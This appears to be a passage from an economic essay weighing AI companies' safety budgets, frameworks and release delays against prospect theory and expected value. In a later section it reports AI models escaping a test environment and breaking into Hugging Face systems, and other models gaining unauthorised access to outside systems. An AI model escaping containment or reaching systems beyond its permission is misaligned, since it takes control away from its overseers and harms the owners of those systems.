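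If Amodei really believed his 25% estimate and weighted it like the students in the 1992 study, he would undervalue safeguards that made a catastrophe slightly less likely. Only someone as pessimistic as Yampolskiy would overvalue them, because the theory gives extra weight to a small chance of survival. The theory makes no clear prediction for LeCun or anyone else with a tiny estimate.

People probably don't hold these numbers firmly enough for such a calculation, and the numbers change too easily as they spread to be a good basis for a budget. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, mocks the habit of making up a number when a question is too complicated. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, argues that the figures have no data behind them and only sound scientific. She also changes one of them by restating Hubinger's ten-year estimate as a forecast for 2030,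 which would at least double the risk per year.

Axios interprets the figure more sympathetically, saying that researchers can use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty. If an executive uses the number that way, the earlier model of ambiguity also suggests too little prevention.

Public statements may be biased as well as vague. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) mentions critics who say AI companies exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and attract regulation that favours them. Curi and colleagues are unconvinced, because dozens of people inside the companies have sounded increasingly worried in conversations with them. Jacob Coxon, the colleague whom Hubinger backed, suspects that public statements instead understate the danger. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that many executives choose sensible-sounding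 words for the press but express fear in private.

Most people who give these estimates do not control a safety budget. Amodei is the clearest exception. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee in September 2026, may also have some influence. Axios quotes him as expecting a permanent loss of control over superintelligence if companies build it without more robust alignment. A board could respond to that conditional forecast by paying for better alignment or delaying superintelligence.

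### All of AI or one release

Almost all these numbers describe the total risk from AI, across every company and over many years. An executive deciding whether to approve one model faces a much smaller risk. City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* reports that Hubinger considers the risk from current models low and worries about superintelligence that emerges when AI systems improve themselves. That view is consistent with a 10% risk over a decade, but CPT makes different predictions about the low risk from a current model and the 10% risk.

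Suppose AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe in the next ten years, and one company's models account for two of those ten percentage points. If the company releases 40 equally risky models, each has about a 0.05% chance of causing the catastrophe. A safeguard that halves the risk from each of the company's models would cut the total from 10% to about 9%.

On the 1992 curve, the apparent value of that safeguard depends on which risk the executives consider. If they consider all of AI, cutting the risk from 10% to 9% seems worth about its true value. If they consider only their own company, cutting the risk from 2% to 1% seems worth 2.3 times its true value. If they consider each release separately, halving a 0.05% risk seems worth about eight times its true value. The hypothesis that AI companies overspend on preventing catastrophes is therefore most plausible for spending that executives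 approve one release at a time, such as safety tests.

Research that makes all future models safer is different, because the company pays for it once and benefits with each release. If executives compare the full cost with the risk from the next release alone, the research will seem worth only a fifth of its true value, even though they overweight that risk. Kunreuther and colleagues describe the same problem in a company considering earthquake protection for a plant with a 25-year life. Managers are far more likely to take the danger seriously if told that the chance of an earthquake is 1 in 5 over the whole period than if told that it is 1 in 100 each year. The two figures describe roughly the same risk, but the annual one covers only one of the 25 years in which the plant would be protected.

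Hubinger's view implies that the assumption of equal risk across releases is wrong. If most of the danger comes from a few future systems, today's models may each carry a risk far below 0.05%, while one later model might carry a risk of 10% or more. Executives who followed the 1992 curve would then either ignore the risk from today's models or be too cautious about it, and they would undervalue partial safeguards for the riskier later model.

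## What AI companies spend on safety

An executive can state a high probability of catastrophe without giving up much, so a company's spending may be better evidence of how seriously it takes the risk. AI companies publish a few figures on computing power, and outside researchers have counted the companies' papers and graded their safety practices. These measures cover only parts of a safety budget, and "safety" means something different in almost every one.

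### Computing power and money

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that safety work used about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development (R&D), according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. The estimate covers a single week, 13 to 20 July, when R&D driven by AI systems used about 12%.

This figure is a share of R&D computing, so it leaves out salaries and any safety checks that run while models serve customers. Anthropic's chief executive writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that the company has always devoted a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to the risks of AI. Both statements can be true, since "efforts" could include staff time and campaigning for regulation.

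Converting the 6% into dollars requires an estimate of what Anthropic spends on computing for R&D. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts the company's total spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That is close to $40 billion a year, compared with $433 million in 2023. Using one frontier lab's accounts, Gan (2026) finds in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that at least 73% of the lab's compute spending went on uses other than serving paying customers. If R&D takes about that share at Anthropic, the company spends roughly $1.8 billion a year on computing for safety. The figure would be $1.2 billion if R&D took half of the total and $2.4 billion if it took all of it.

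Anthropic could afford to spend more on safety. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's October filing to sell shares to the public, reports third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion and $131 billion on hand. The estimated $1.8 billion is less than 3% of a year's revenue at that rate. But Anthropic has also committed to about $800 billion of future computing costs.

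OpenAI's best-known safety figure is its 2023 pledge to devote, over four years, 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence. OpenAI dissolved the team responsible in May 2024. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received anything close to 20%.

OpenAI fixed the amount of its pledge in 2023, so even if it had kept the pledge in full, that amount would have shrunk as a share of its computing. Josh You estimates that OpenAI's compute spending triples each year. At that rate, a fifth of one year's spending would be less than 1% of the spending three years later. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts OpenAI's total costs for 2025 at $34 billion and its revenue at $13.07 billion.

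In August 2026, OpenAI said that new safety monitoring added about 20% to its computing needs, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. On that basis, a job that used to take 100 units of computing takes 120, and monitoring accounts for a sixth of the new total. That share can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 6%, because the overhead applies to the work OpenAI monitors, and Anthropic's figure may not include monitoring.

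Proposals for how much companies should spend are much higher than 6%. Gan cites a 2024 paper in which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues urge developers to spend at least a third of their R&D money on making AI safe and using it ethically. At Anthropic, a third of R&D computing would cost about $9.7 billion a year. In the LessWrong post *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd (2026) proposes devoting a quarter of all computing to safety once models reach a certain level of capability. ptd chose that share partly because safety often makes up 20% to 30% of the capital cost of a nuclear plant. The comparison is rough because nuclear engineers know far more than AI developers about which safeguards work.

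### Catastrophes and everyday harms

None of these figures shows how a company divides its safety work between rare catastrophes and everyday harms. Published research gives a partial picture. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,157 papers on generative AI by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI from January 2020 to March 2025. It classified 383 of them, or 18%, as research on safety and reliability, with the help of an AI model. The share at six leading American universities was 13%.

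The companies' safety research increasingly focused on alignment and on testing models before release. Their interest in bias faded, and Strauss and colleagues found that only academic researchers still studied it. Just 4% of corporate papers dealt with a group of high-stakes problems that arise once people use the models, including misinformation, persuasion, medical and financial advice, false statements and copyright.

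Many of the alignment papers may have little to do with catastrophes. Strauss and colleagues count as alignment any training that adjusts a model's behaviour using human or AI feedback, and companies use the same training to make chatbots follow instructions. The papers are therefore uncertain evidence of the bias towards catastrophes that CPT predicts.

Commercial motives could produce the same pattern without any bias in how executives weigh probabilities. A company that studies how its product harms users may find evidence that drives away customers or attracts regulators. Strauss and colleagues think this discourages companies from doing such research thoroughly or publishing it. Lawyers and product teams may also work on everyday harms without writing papers.

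Companies also have reasons to keep other safety research private. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), which counts papers by three leading developers from January 2022 to July 2024, notes that publishing can help competitors and that writing a paper takes time. Neither count measures how much work of either kind goes unpublished.

Frontier safety frameworks, the policies in which companies tie safeguards to dangerous capabilities, lean more clearly towards catastrophes. OpenAI's April 2025 version tracked biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. It left persuasion, which an earlier version had covered, to the company's other policies. Frameworks of this kind also leave out biased answers, small-scale fraud and harm to vulnerable users. Strauss and colleagues similarly criticise companies' public risk disclosures for concentrating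 on deliberate misuse and giving little attention to comparable harm from ordinary commercial use. However, a framework doesn't show how much a company spends, and everyday harms may take up more of its staff and computing than the catastrophes its framework describes.

Grades from outside reviewers suggest the opposite. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, grades nine companies separately on current harms and existential safety.

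| Company | Current harms | Existential safety | Safety frameworks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | D+ | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | D+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | D | C | C |
| Meta | D- | F | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | C- | F | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | C- | F | D- | D- |
| xAI | F | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D- | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F |

Seven of the nine companies got better grades on current harms than on existential safety, and the other two failed both. The opposite pattern would seem more likely if executives were overspending on preventing catastrophes at the expense of everyday harms. But grades measure performance, and the standard for existential safety may be much harder to meet. A company could spend most of its safety budget on controlling superintelligence and still get a D, because nobody has shown how to do it.

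The institute's grades are evidence against the idea that these companies do too much about everyday harms, let alone about both everyday harms and rare catastrophes. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) similarly concludes that work on responsible AI is growing more slowly than the use of AI.

### What expected value would justify

A simple calculation shows how large a safety budget a company could justify from its own expected losses. Suppose a catastrophe would destroy the whole value of the company. The market valued Anthropic at about $965 billion in June 2026, according to Rolfes (2026), an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, so that is the loss L. Suppose also that every $2 billion the company spends in a year halves the remaining chance of a catastrophe in that year. If p is the chance with no safety spending, then spending s billion dollars leaves a chance of

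p·2^(−s/2)

The company should keep spending until the last dollar reduces its expected loss by exactly a dollar. With L in billions of dollars, that happens when

s = 2·log₂(0.35·p·L)

or at zero if the formula gives a negative number. To count losses to outsiders as well, we can add them to L. The table assumes that outsiders would lose $10 trillion. Its last column shows what executives would spend if they considered only the company's own loss and followed the 1992 version of CPT, including diminishing sensitivity, with no spending and no catastrophe as their reference point.

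| Yearly risk with no safety spending | Best for the company | Best when everyone's losses count | CPT prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $0 | $3.9 billion | $0 |
| 1% | $3.5 billion | $10.5 billion | $7.5 billion |
| 10% | $10.1 billion | $17.1 billion | $14.4 billion |

By the private benchmark, Anthropic's estimated $1.8 billion would be too much at a risk of 0.1%, where even the first dollar would save the company only about 33 cents. It would be about half the best amount at a risk of 1%, and less than a fifth at 10%. The spending would go from too much to too little at a risk of just under 0.6%.

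Once outsiders' losses count, $1.8 billion is too little in every row of the table, and at any risk above about 0.05%. The size of those losses matters most when the risk is low. The LessWrong post puts the damage from the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear disaster at $700 billion. If an AI catastrophe did that much harm to outsiders, a 0.1% risk would still justify no spending. At that risk, $1.8 billion would be too little only if the total loss exceeded about $5.4 trillion.

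Estimates from inside the industry do not clearly place Anthropic in any one row. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade works out to at least 1% a year if the risk is spread evenly, but he was describing AI as a whole. If one company accounted for a fifth of that risk, as in the earlier example about releases, its share would be about 0.2% a year. The company could then justify spending $5.9 billion if it counted everyone's losses, but nothing if it counted only its own. Hubinger's estimate presumably also allows for some safety work, so the risk without any would be higher.

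The assumed return on spending matters as much as the risk. If it took $10 billion to halve the chance of a catastrophe, the company's own losses would justify no spending if that chance started at 1%, but $27 billion if it started at 10%. If halving it took only $500 million, the best amount to spend at a 1% chance would be $1.9 billion, almost exactly the estimate for Anthropic. An observer could therefore justify nearly any judgment of the company's budget by assuming a different return.

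The $1.8 billion is also an uncertain measure of spending against catastrophes, because it leaves out salaries and may include work on everyday harms.

### Which explanation fits

Safety spending gives CPT some support only if the risk is low. At a risk of 0.2%, Anthropic would be spending more than its own expected losses justify, possibly because it overweights a rare catastrophe. Even at 0.1%, probability weighting alone would lead executives to spend about $2.8 billion. The table shows zero at that risk because diminishing sensitivity makes the first few hundred million dollars of spending feel especially costly. Executives who take the current safety budget for granted might not feel that cost.

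Concern for other people would explain the same spending without any distortion of probabilities. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against other goals. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026) lists these goals as the interests of people its conduct affects and the development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Spending above the private benchmark could mean that its directors take this duty seriously.

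At a risk of 1% or more, CPT predicts the company's spending less accurately than expected value does. CPT predicts $7.5 billion and expected value predicts $3.5 billion, but estimated spending is $1.8 billion. Using the recent pooled estimates of people's attitudes to risk lowers CPT's prediction to $4.3 billion, which is still too high. To explain why the company would spend so little, we would need some other pressure or a belief that extra spending achieves less than the calculation assumes.

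Competition is an obvious candidate explanation for how much AI companies spend on safety, and Anthropic's statements support it. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it would expect its figures, which include its allocation of computing power, to change if developers coordinated on slowing down. Mowshowitz takes the share-offering document to mean that Anthropic will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. Anthropic's expectation that it would spend differently if its rivals cooperated is consistent with most race models.

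Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), on the latest Safety Index, reports a similar weakening of key safety commitments across the industry while models became more powerful. Growing competition could explain this change. Under CPT, a growing risk should usually make executives spend more, even if they underreact to it.

Limited liability has probably become less important for the largest developers. Trout thought Anthropic could survive a $20 billion liability only with new investment. Anthropic now has $131 billion on hand and could pay that amount from its own funds, although it needs much of the money for computing. A richer company has more to lose, so under the private benchmark, the same catastrophe justifies more safety spending. In the calculation above, at a 1% risk, a company worth $100 billion would spend nothing, while one worth $965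 billion would spend $3.5 billion.

In the share-offering document, Anthropic also warns investors about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The warning is weak evidence of how executives weigh the risk, because a company selling shares has a legal incentive to mention anything that could go badly wrong. It also has a reason to reassure buyers about costs. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic used the document to play down the danger and its willingness to pay for safety.

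The evidence on how companies divide safety spending between catastrophes and everyday harms does not favour CPT either. Their papers and frameworks focus more on catastrophes, but they get better grades for handling everyday harms. Competition and limited liability should shift spending towards everyday harms, as the earlier table of predictions shows, but companies might also spend more on these problems simply because they judge them easier to solve.

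### Why better accounts might not settle it

More disclosure would help, but someone would first have to decide which work counts as safety. Research that makes a model more reliable protects users and also makes the product easier to sell. If Anthropic would have done half of its safety research for commercial reasons anyway, the additional computing to reduce risk would cost only about $900 million a year. The calculation compares the benefits and costs of safety alone, so it should use that smaller figure, which an ordinary budget would not show.

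Regulators who wanted to set a minimum safety budget would face the same problem. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes requiring companies to publish almost all the code and results from the computing they reserve for safety, so that auditors would not have to separate safety research from capability research. A developer would have less reason to label capability research as safety, because its rivals could use whatever it discovered. The rule might also discourage useful safety research that is dangerous or expensive to share.

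Counting the computing itself is easier. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes Anthropic describing it as among the "most verifiable inputs" to AI R&D. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log and classify every computing job, so that auditors could check how much went to improving capabilities. Dean and Larsen think that companies could cheat the basic method, but that extra checks could limit the error to about 6%. An error of that size would still allow auditors to detect a large cut in capability research, but would make the method much less useful for checking a safety share that is itself about 6%.

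Outside experts who inspect a company's records may not be allowed to publish what they find. When the evaluation organisation METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that the details could help other developers. The assessment did not concern safety spending, but a company could object to publishing a detailed account of its computing for the same reason.

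Some of the largest safety costs may be lost revenue, which doesn't appear in a safety budget. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. If the company held back a model that would have raised a quarter's revenue by 5%, it would lose about $840 million in sales, almost half of what it may spend on safety computing in a year. A company that delays risky releases could therefore be more cautious than one that spends more on safety research but releases everything on schedule.

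Growth also makes budgets harder to interpret. If a company's computing costs quadruple in a year, as Josh You estimates Anthropic's do, and safety's share stays at 6%, spending on safety computing quadruples too. Executives would appear much more worried than the year before if judged by dollars spent, but no more worried if judged by the share.

The risk reduction from each extra dollar is the hardest missing figure to estimate. Gan assumes that a company initially uses 50% of its computing for capability research, 5% for safety and 45% for customers. The company then moves some computing from customers to safety, much of it early, so customers receive 11.5% less service than they otherwise would have while AI advances to a level beyond top human experts. In the model, this lowers the chance of a catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in a less pessimistic version. These reductions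 come from judgements built into the scenario rather than from measurements.

Gan also finds that the best source of extra computing for safety depends on how a company uses the rest. When capability research takes more than about 64% of the total, customers lose less if the company cuts that research than if it takes computing from them directly, even if they could use all the computing that becomes free once the research is finished. The lab whose accounts Gan examined may be above that level. If so, taking the computing from capability research would be better for its customers, though the company might still refuse for fear of falling behind a rival.

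## Decisions AI companies have made about catastrophic risk

A documented decision sometimes shows why a company spent money, which a budget does not. The company usually gives reasons for the decision, and outsiders can compare them with what its rivals and governments were doing at the time. In five decisions between April 2025 and December 2026, companies added safeguards, delayed models and rewrote their own rules.

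Publicly known decisions overstate how often AI companies adopt safeguards, because companies announce the safeguards they adopt and rarely mention the ones they reject. Suppose a company considers 100 safeguards, adopts and announces 20, and mentions only two of the 80 it rejects. In the public record, it would appear to have adopted 20 of 22, or 91%, when it adopted 20%. Announced decisions are therefore better evidence of why companies act than of how cautious they are overall.

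### Safeguards that Anthropic had not shown it needed

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with a stricter set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), though it did not know whether the model was capable enough to need them. Its frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, reserved ASL-3 for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

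In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic explained why it activated these protections for Claude Opus 4. Its previous model had improved on tests related to biological weapons, so it decided to have the protections ready for the next one, before they became necessary, and to start fixing their faults early. Opus 4 then did clearly better on some of the tests, and some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had examined.

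Anthropic added more than 100 security controls, mainly to stop thieves from copying the model. It also trained separate AI models to screen conversations for help with biological weapons. The screening models needed a "moderate" amount of extra computing power and sometimes blocked legitimate requests. About 5.2% of employees worked in security or related roles, near the bottom of the 5% to 10% range the company had expected ASL-3 to require. Anthropic did not publish a total cost.

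The motive for such a decision is hard to infer. Suppose the protections cost $50 million and would eliminate a 0.1% chance of an attack that would cost the company $20 billion and society $200 billion. The protections are worth only $20 million by the private benchmark. An executive who fits the 1992 estimates would pay up to about $88 million, so CPT could explain the purchase, but one who fits the recent pooled estimates would pay at most about $26 million. An executive with accurate weights who cared about the victims would also buy the protections, because they are worth $200 million by the social benchmark.

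The details of the decision fit CPT less well. The theory predicts extra spending to eliminate a risk, but Anthropic did not try to eliminate this one. The screening initially covered only biological weapons, and the security controls were not designed to stop hackers working for governments. In the month of the release, the company also narrowed the security standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders, where before it had excluded only highly sophisticated ones working under a government's control. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting around its safeguards.

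Anthropic's rules may explain the timing better than any judgement about probability. As Anthropic describes the policy, a model needed the stricter protections unless the company had determined that the model was sufficiently far below the danger threshold. Anthropic could not determine this for Opus 4. The rule applies to any danger the company cannot rule out, whether its probability is 5% or one in a million, so an executive who follows it does not have to weight a probability.

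Reputation is another possible motive, since a company that markets itself as careful benefits from visible caution. Legal exposure probably mattered less at the time. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum from the day the news broke, notes that the United States had no binding rules on frontier AI and that such safety policies were voluntary. Customers had little reason to demand protections that occasionally blocked their questions.

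Uncertainty about biological weapons remained. In a review of its policy, Anthropic (2026) said its models now passed most of the quick tests, but that even an extensive laboratory trial had given ambiguous results. It kept the ASL-3 protections, describing their cost as "reasonable", but was much less willing to promise protections that might cost more.

### Rules that depend on rivals

A company that promises to be careful whatever its rivals do may lose customers to a less careful one. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), if another developer releases a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements for that kind of danger. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the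 rival's, a condition it says is meant to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety".

The clause cost OpenAI nothing to adopt and could save it money later. Fortune (2025) reported that it drew immediate criticism, but it can be defended in terms of expected value. Suppose terrorists would use whichever powerful model has the weakest safeguards, and their chance of success is 1% with an unprotected model and 0.1% with a protected one. If every other developer protects its models, OpenAI's safeguards lower the risk by 0.9 percentage points. Once a rival releases an unprotected model, the risk is 1% whatever OpenAI does.

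Executives who overweight rare disasters would also accept the clause that lets OpenAI relax its safeguards when a competitor does, because a safeguard that leaves the probability of disaster unchanged has no value under any weighting curve. The clause is therefore poor evidence against cumulative prospect theory. It shows that OpenAI expected competition to affect its safety decisions. It also has a weakness familiar from race models, since OpenAI can relax its safeguards each time the least careful developer does, as long as it keeps them slightly stronger.

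Anthropic went further in February 2026. Its earlier policy committed it to pausing development if it could not keep risks acceptable, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The new version replaced that commitment with plans for the company and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone. One executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

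Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. First, tests could not show clearly when a model became dangerous, which weakened the company's case for action by others. Second, governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Third, the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited a study by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting a model against the most capable government hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

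The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* lists what the company will do in different competitive situations once a model can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while the lead lasts |
| All competitors with such models have strong safety measures | Match or exceed them, with delays if necessary |
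| One competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could afford | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A competitor with weak safeguards is close behind | No specific commitment to delay |

The last row is not in Anthropic's list, but it follows from what the list leaves out. It describes the situation in which the model by Armstrong and colleagues predicts that a well-informed leader will take risks. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause even in situations its commitments don't cover, so the policy permits caution in this situation without requiring it.

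Competition explains the change better than probability weighting does, because Anthropic did not claim that catastrophe had become less likely. Loss aversion might explain why Anthropic kept the protections it already had but dropped its commitment to stricter ones it had not yet built. But the existing protections were also the affordable ones, so ordinary cost-benefit reasoning would lead to the same choice.

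Critics disagreed about how much the change mattered. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz wrote that the company was basically giving up on hard commitments, though he preferred that it do so openly rather than silently break its promises later. If Anthropic would never have paused alone, the old promise overstated its caution and the new policy is more accurate.

Some of the remaining rules are no longer entirely voluntary. Anthropic notes in its review that California, New York and the European Union have started to require frontier developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework to show how its practices fit the Californian and European requirements. A safety plan written after such laws took effect is weaker evidence of what executives believe about rare disasters, because the company has to publish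 one whatever they believe.

### Holding back models that can hack

In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to sell its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the general public, citing a leap in its hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organisations so they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI concluded that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its practical advantage in finding flaws was unclear.

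On 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. According to the company's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic had therefore given up about two months of general sales, while the selected organisations had time to repair their software.

This was not clearly an attempt to avoid an unlikely extreme, because criminals were likely to misuse a model that was good at hacking, even if the worst possible attack was improbable. If the executives thought serious misuse had a 60% chance, the 1992 curve predicts that they would undervalue a small reduction in that chance by about 30%. A two-month delay could still be worthwhile by expected value, because the work defenders do in that time continues to protect them after the release.

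A restricted release can also be good marketing, because it suggests that the product is unusually powerful, and the organisations that get it first may become loyal customers. But not all investors welcome warnings about danger. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) mentions a report that some Anthropic investors wanted Amodei to talk less about catastrophe, though another investor called the company's warnings credible.

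On 12 June, the US Commerce Department imposed a further delay by using export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and the company could not restore them until 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). After that, any developer with a powerful hacking model had a reason to be careful even by its private benchmark.

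OpenAI faced a similar decision in August while developing a model called Astra. The company said it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In July, other OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and broken into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

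OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company responded by pausing one stage of training for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release and putting its largest planned run of that kind on hold. OpenAI also required stronger barriers between its models and the internet, and said these barriers had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Some work on Astra continued under the new controls.

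The pause looks more like learning from experience than overweighting a stated probability. Like Shafran's participants, OpenAI changed course after something went wrong, stopping some work immediately after the Hugging Face incident. By then, its framework had listed advanced hacking as a possible route to catastrophe for more than a year. OpenAI had also warned in the framework that a model able to escape its safeguards could undermine the company's control of other risks.

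Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, after the company accidentally gave them internet access. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic said its safeguards made a pause unnecessary, days before OpenAI announced its own. The companies' rules may partly explain why they acted differently. Under its framework, OpenAI was to halt development of a model at the critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards, while Anthropic had, six months earlier, removed its commitment to pause. The incidents also differed, since Anthropic's models did not technically escape.

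OpenAI had other reasons to stop. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety organisation Fathom, told Axios that more OpenAI researchers would have left without a pause. TechSpot suggested that a threat by US Senator Bernie Sanders might have influenced the company. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, and another escape could have frightened investors.

The pause is nevertheless a problem for the simplest race models. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* quotes Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the safety organisation Apollo Research, as saying that slowing down alone "worsens your positioning in the race". OpenAI paused anyway, and Fortune reported on 26 September that it was pausing training for a second time after another escape. However, two weeks is a short delay, and by mid-November the company was selling a flagship model, GPT-6.2 Astra.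 Competition may limit how long a company can pause, even if it does not prevent every pause.

### Removing hacking skills from a model

The Chinese developer Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro to reduce the model's hacking ability. This lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%.

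The model failed 19% of the test, twice the 9.5% it would have failed with the material included. It still improved on its predecessor by 48 percentage points, about 83% of the 57.5 points it could have gained. If Moonshot's executives used the previous model as their reference point, they would see a slightly smaller gain, but if they used the version they could have built, they would see a loss, and loss aversion would make the safeguard harder to accept.

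Moonshot had a particular reason to remove the material during training. In November 2026 it released the model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, so anyone could run it on their own computers. Moonshot cannot monitor those copies for misuse or add safeguards to them later, as a company that keeps its weights private can. Changing what the model learned is one of the few protections that still work after such a release, although users may be able to reverse it with further training.

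Partial protection of this kind does not fit a strong desire to eliminate a risk. A model that scores 81% could still help a skilled attacker, and Moonshot could have removed much more of the danger by keeping the weights private. Expected value explains the choice more easily. Most customers do not need help with cyberattacks, so losing that ability may have done the company little harm, while releasing the weights attracts users. A smooth weighting curve could also favour a partial safeguard if Moonshot thought the remaining risk was very small, but the score is not evidence of how large Moonshot thought that risk was.

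The company also had reason to reassure governments. In July, 235 companies signed a letter defending open-weight models. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, interprets it as an attempt to discourage the US government from restricting such models, and considers the worry about restrictions reasonable after what happened to Claude Fable 5. A developer that depends on open weights gains if officials believe that these models can be reasonably safe. Announcing that it has reduced a model's hacking ability helps persuade them, though sincere concern about misuse would have led to the same announcement.

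### A slowdown that everyone shares

A company that is cautious on its own is at a competitive disadvantage, which an agreement could reduce. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the statement as a request for the means to slow down if that ever became necessary, not for an immediate slowdown.

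The signatories gave up nothing by signing, so the statement is weak evidence of how much they would spend to prevent a catastrophe. It is better evidence that they saw competition as the obstacle. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to a game in which everyone would benefit from restraint but each player does better by defecting.

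Support for a slowdown became more specific in September. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay urging companies to slow down together, and the leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Amodei wanted the government to mediate talks between the companies, or at least make them legally possible.

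Six days later, four people who paid for AI subscriptions sued the companies. They argue that an agreement among rivals to develop AI more slowly than competition would require is illegal, because subscribers would get less for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They do not object to a company slowing its own work for safety.

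In most race models, a common rule improves the outcome, which supports Amodei's case for coordination, but such a rule might also save the companies some of the cost of competing. Executives could therefore support it without overweighting catastrophe or caring about anyone outside the company. Unusually, the lawsuit also makes the fear of losing in court a reason not to cooperate on safety.

The government offered more limited cooperation. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on 29 September, covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is not legally binding, although *Super Intelligence, Safety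 Promises* (Open Magazine) says the White House was considering whether to make it so.

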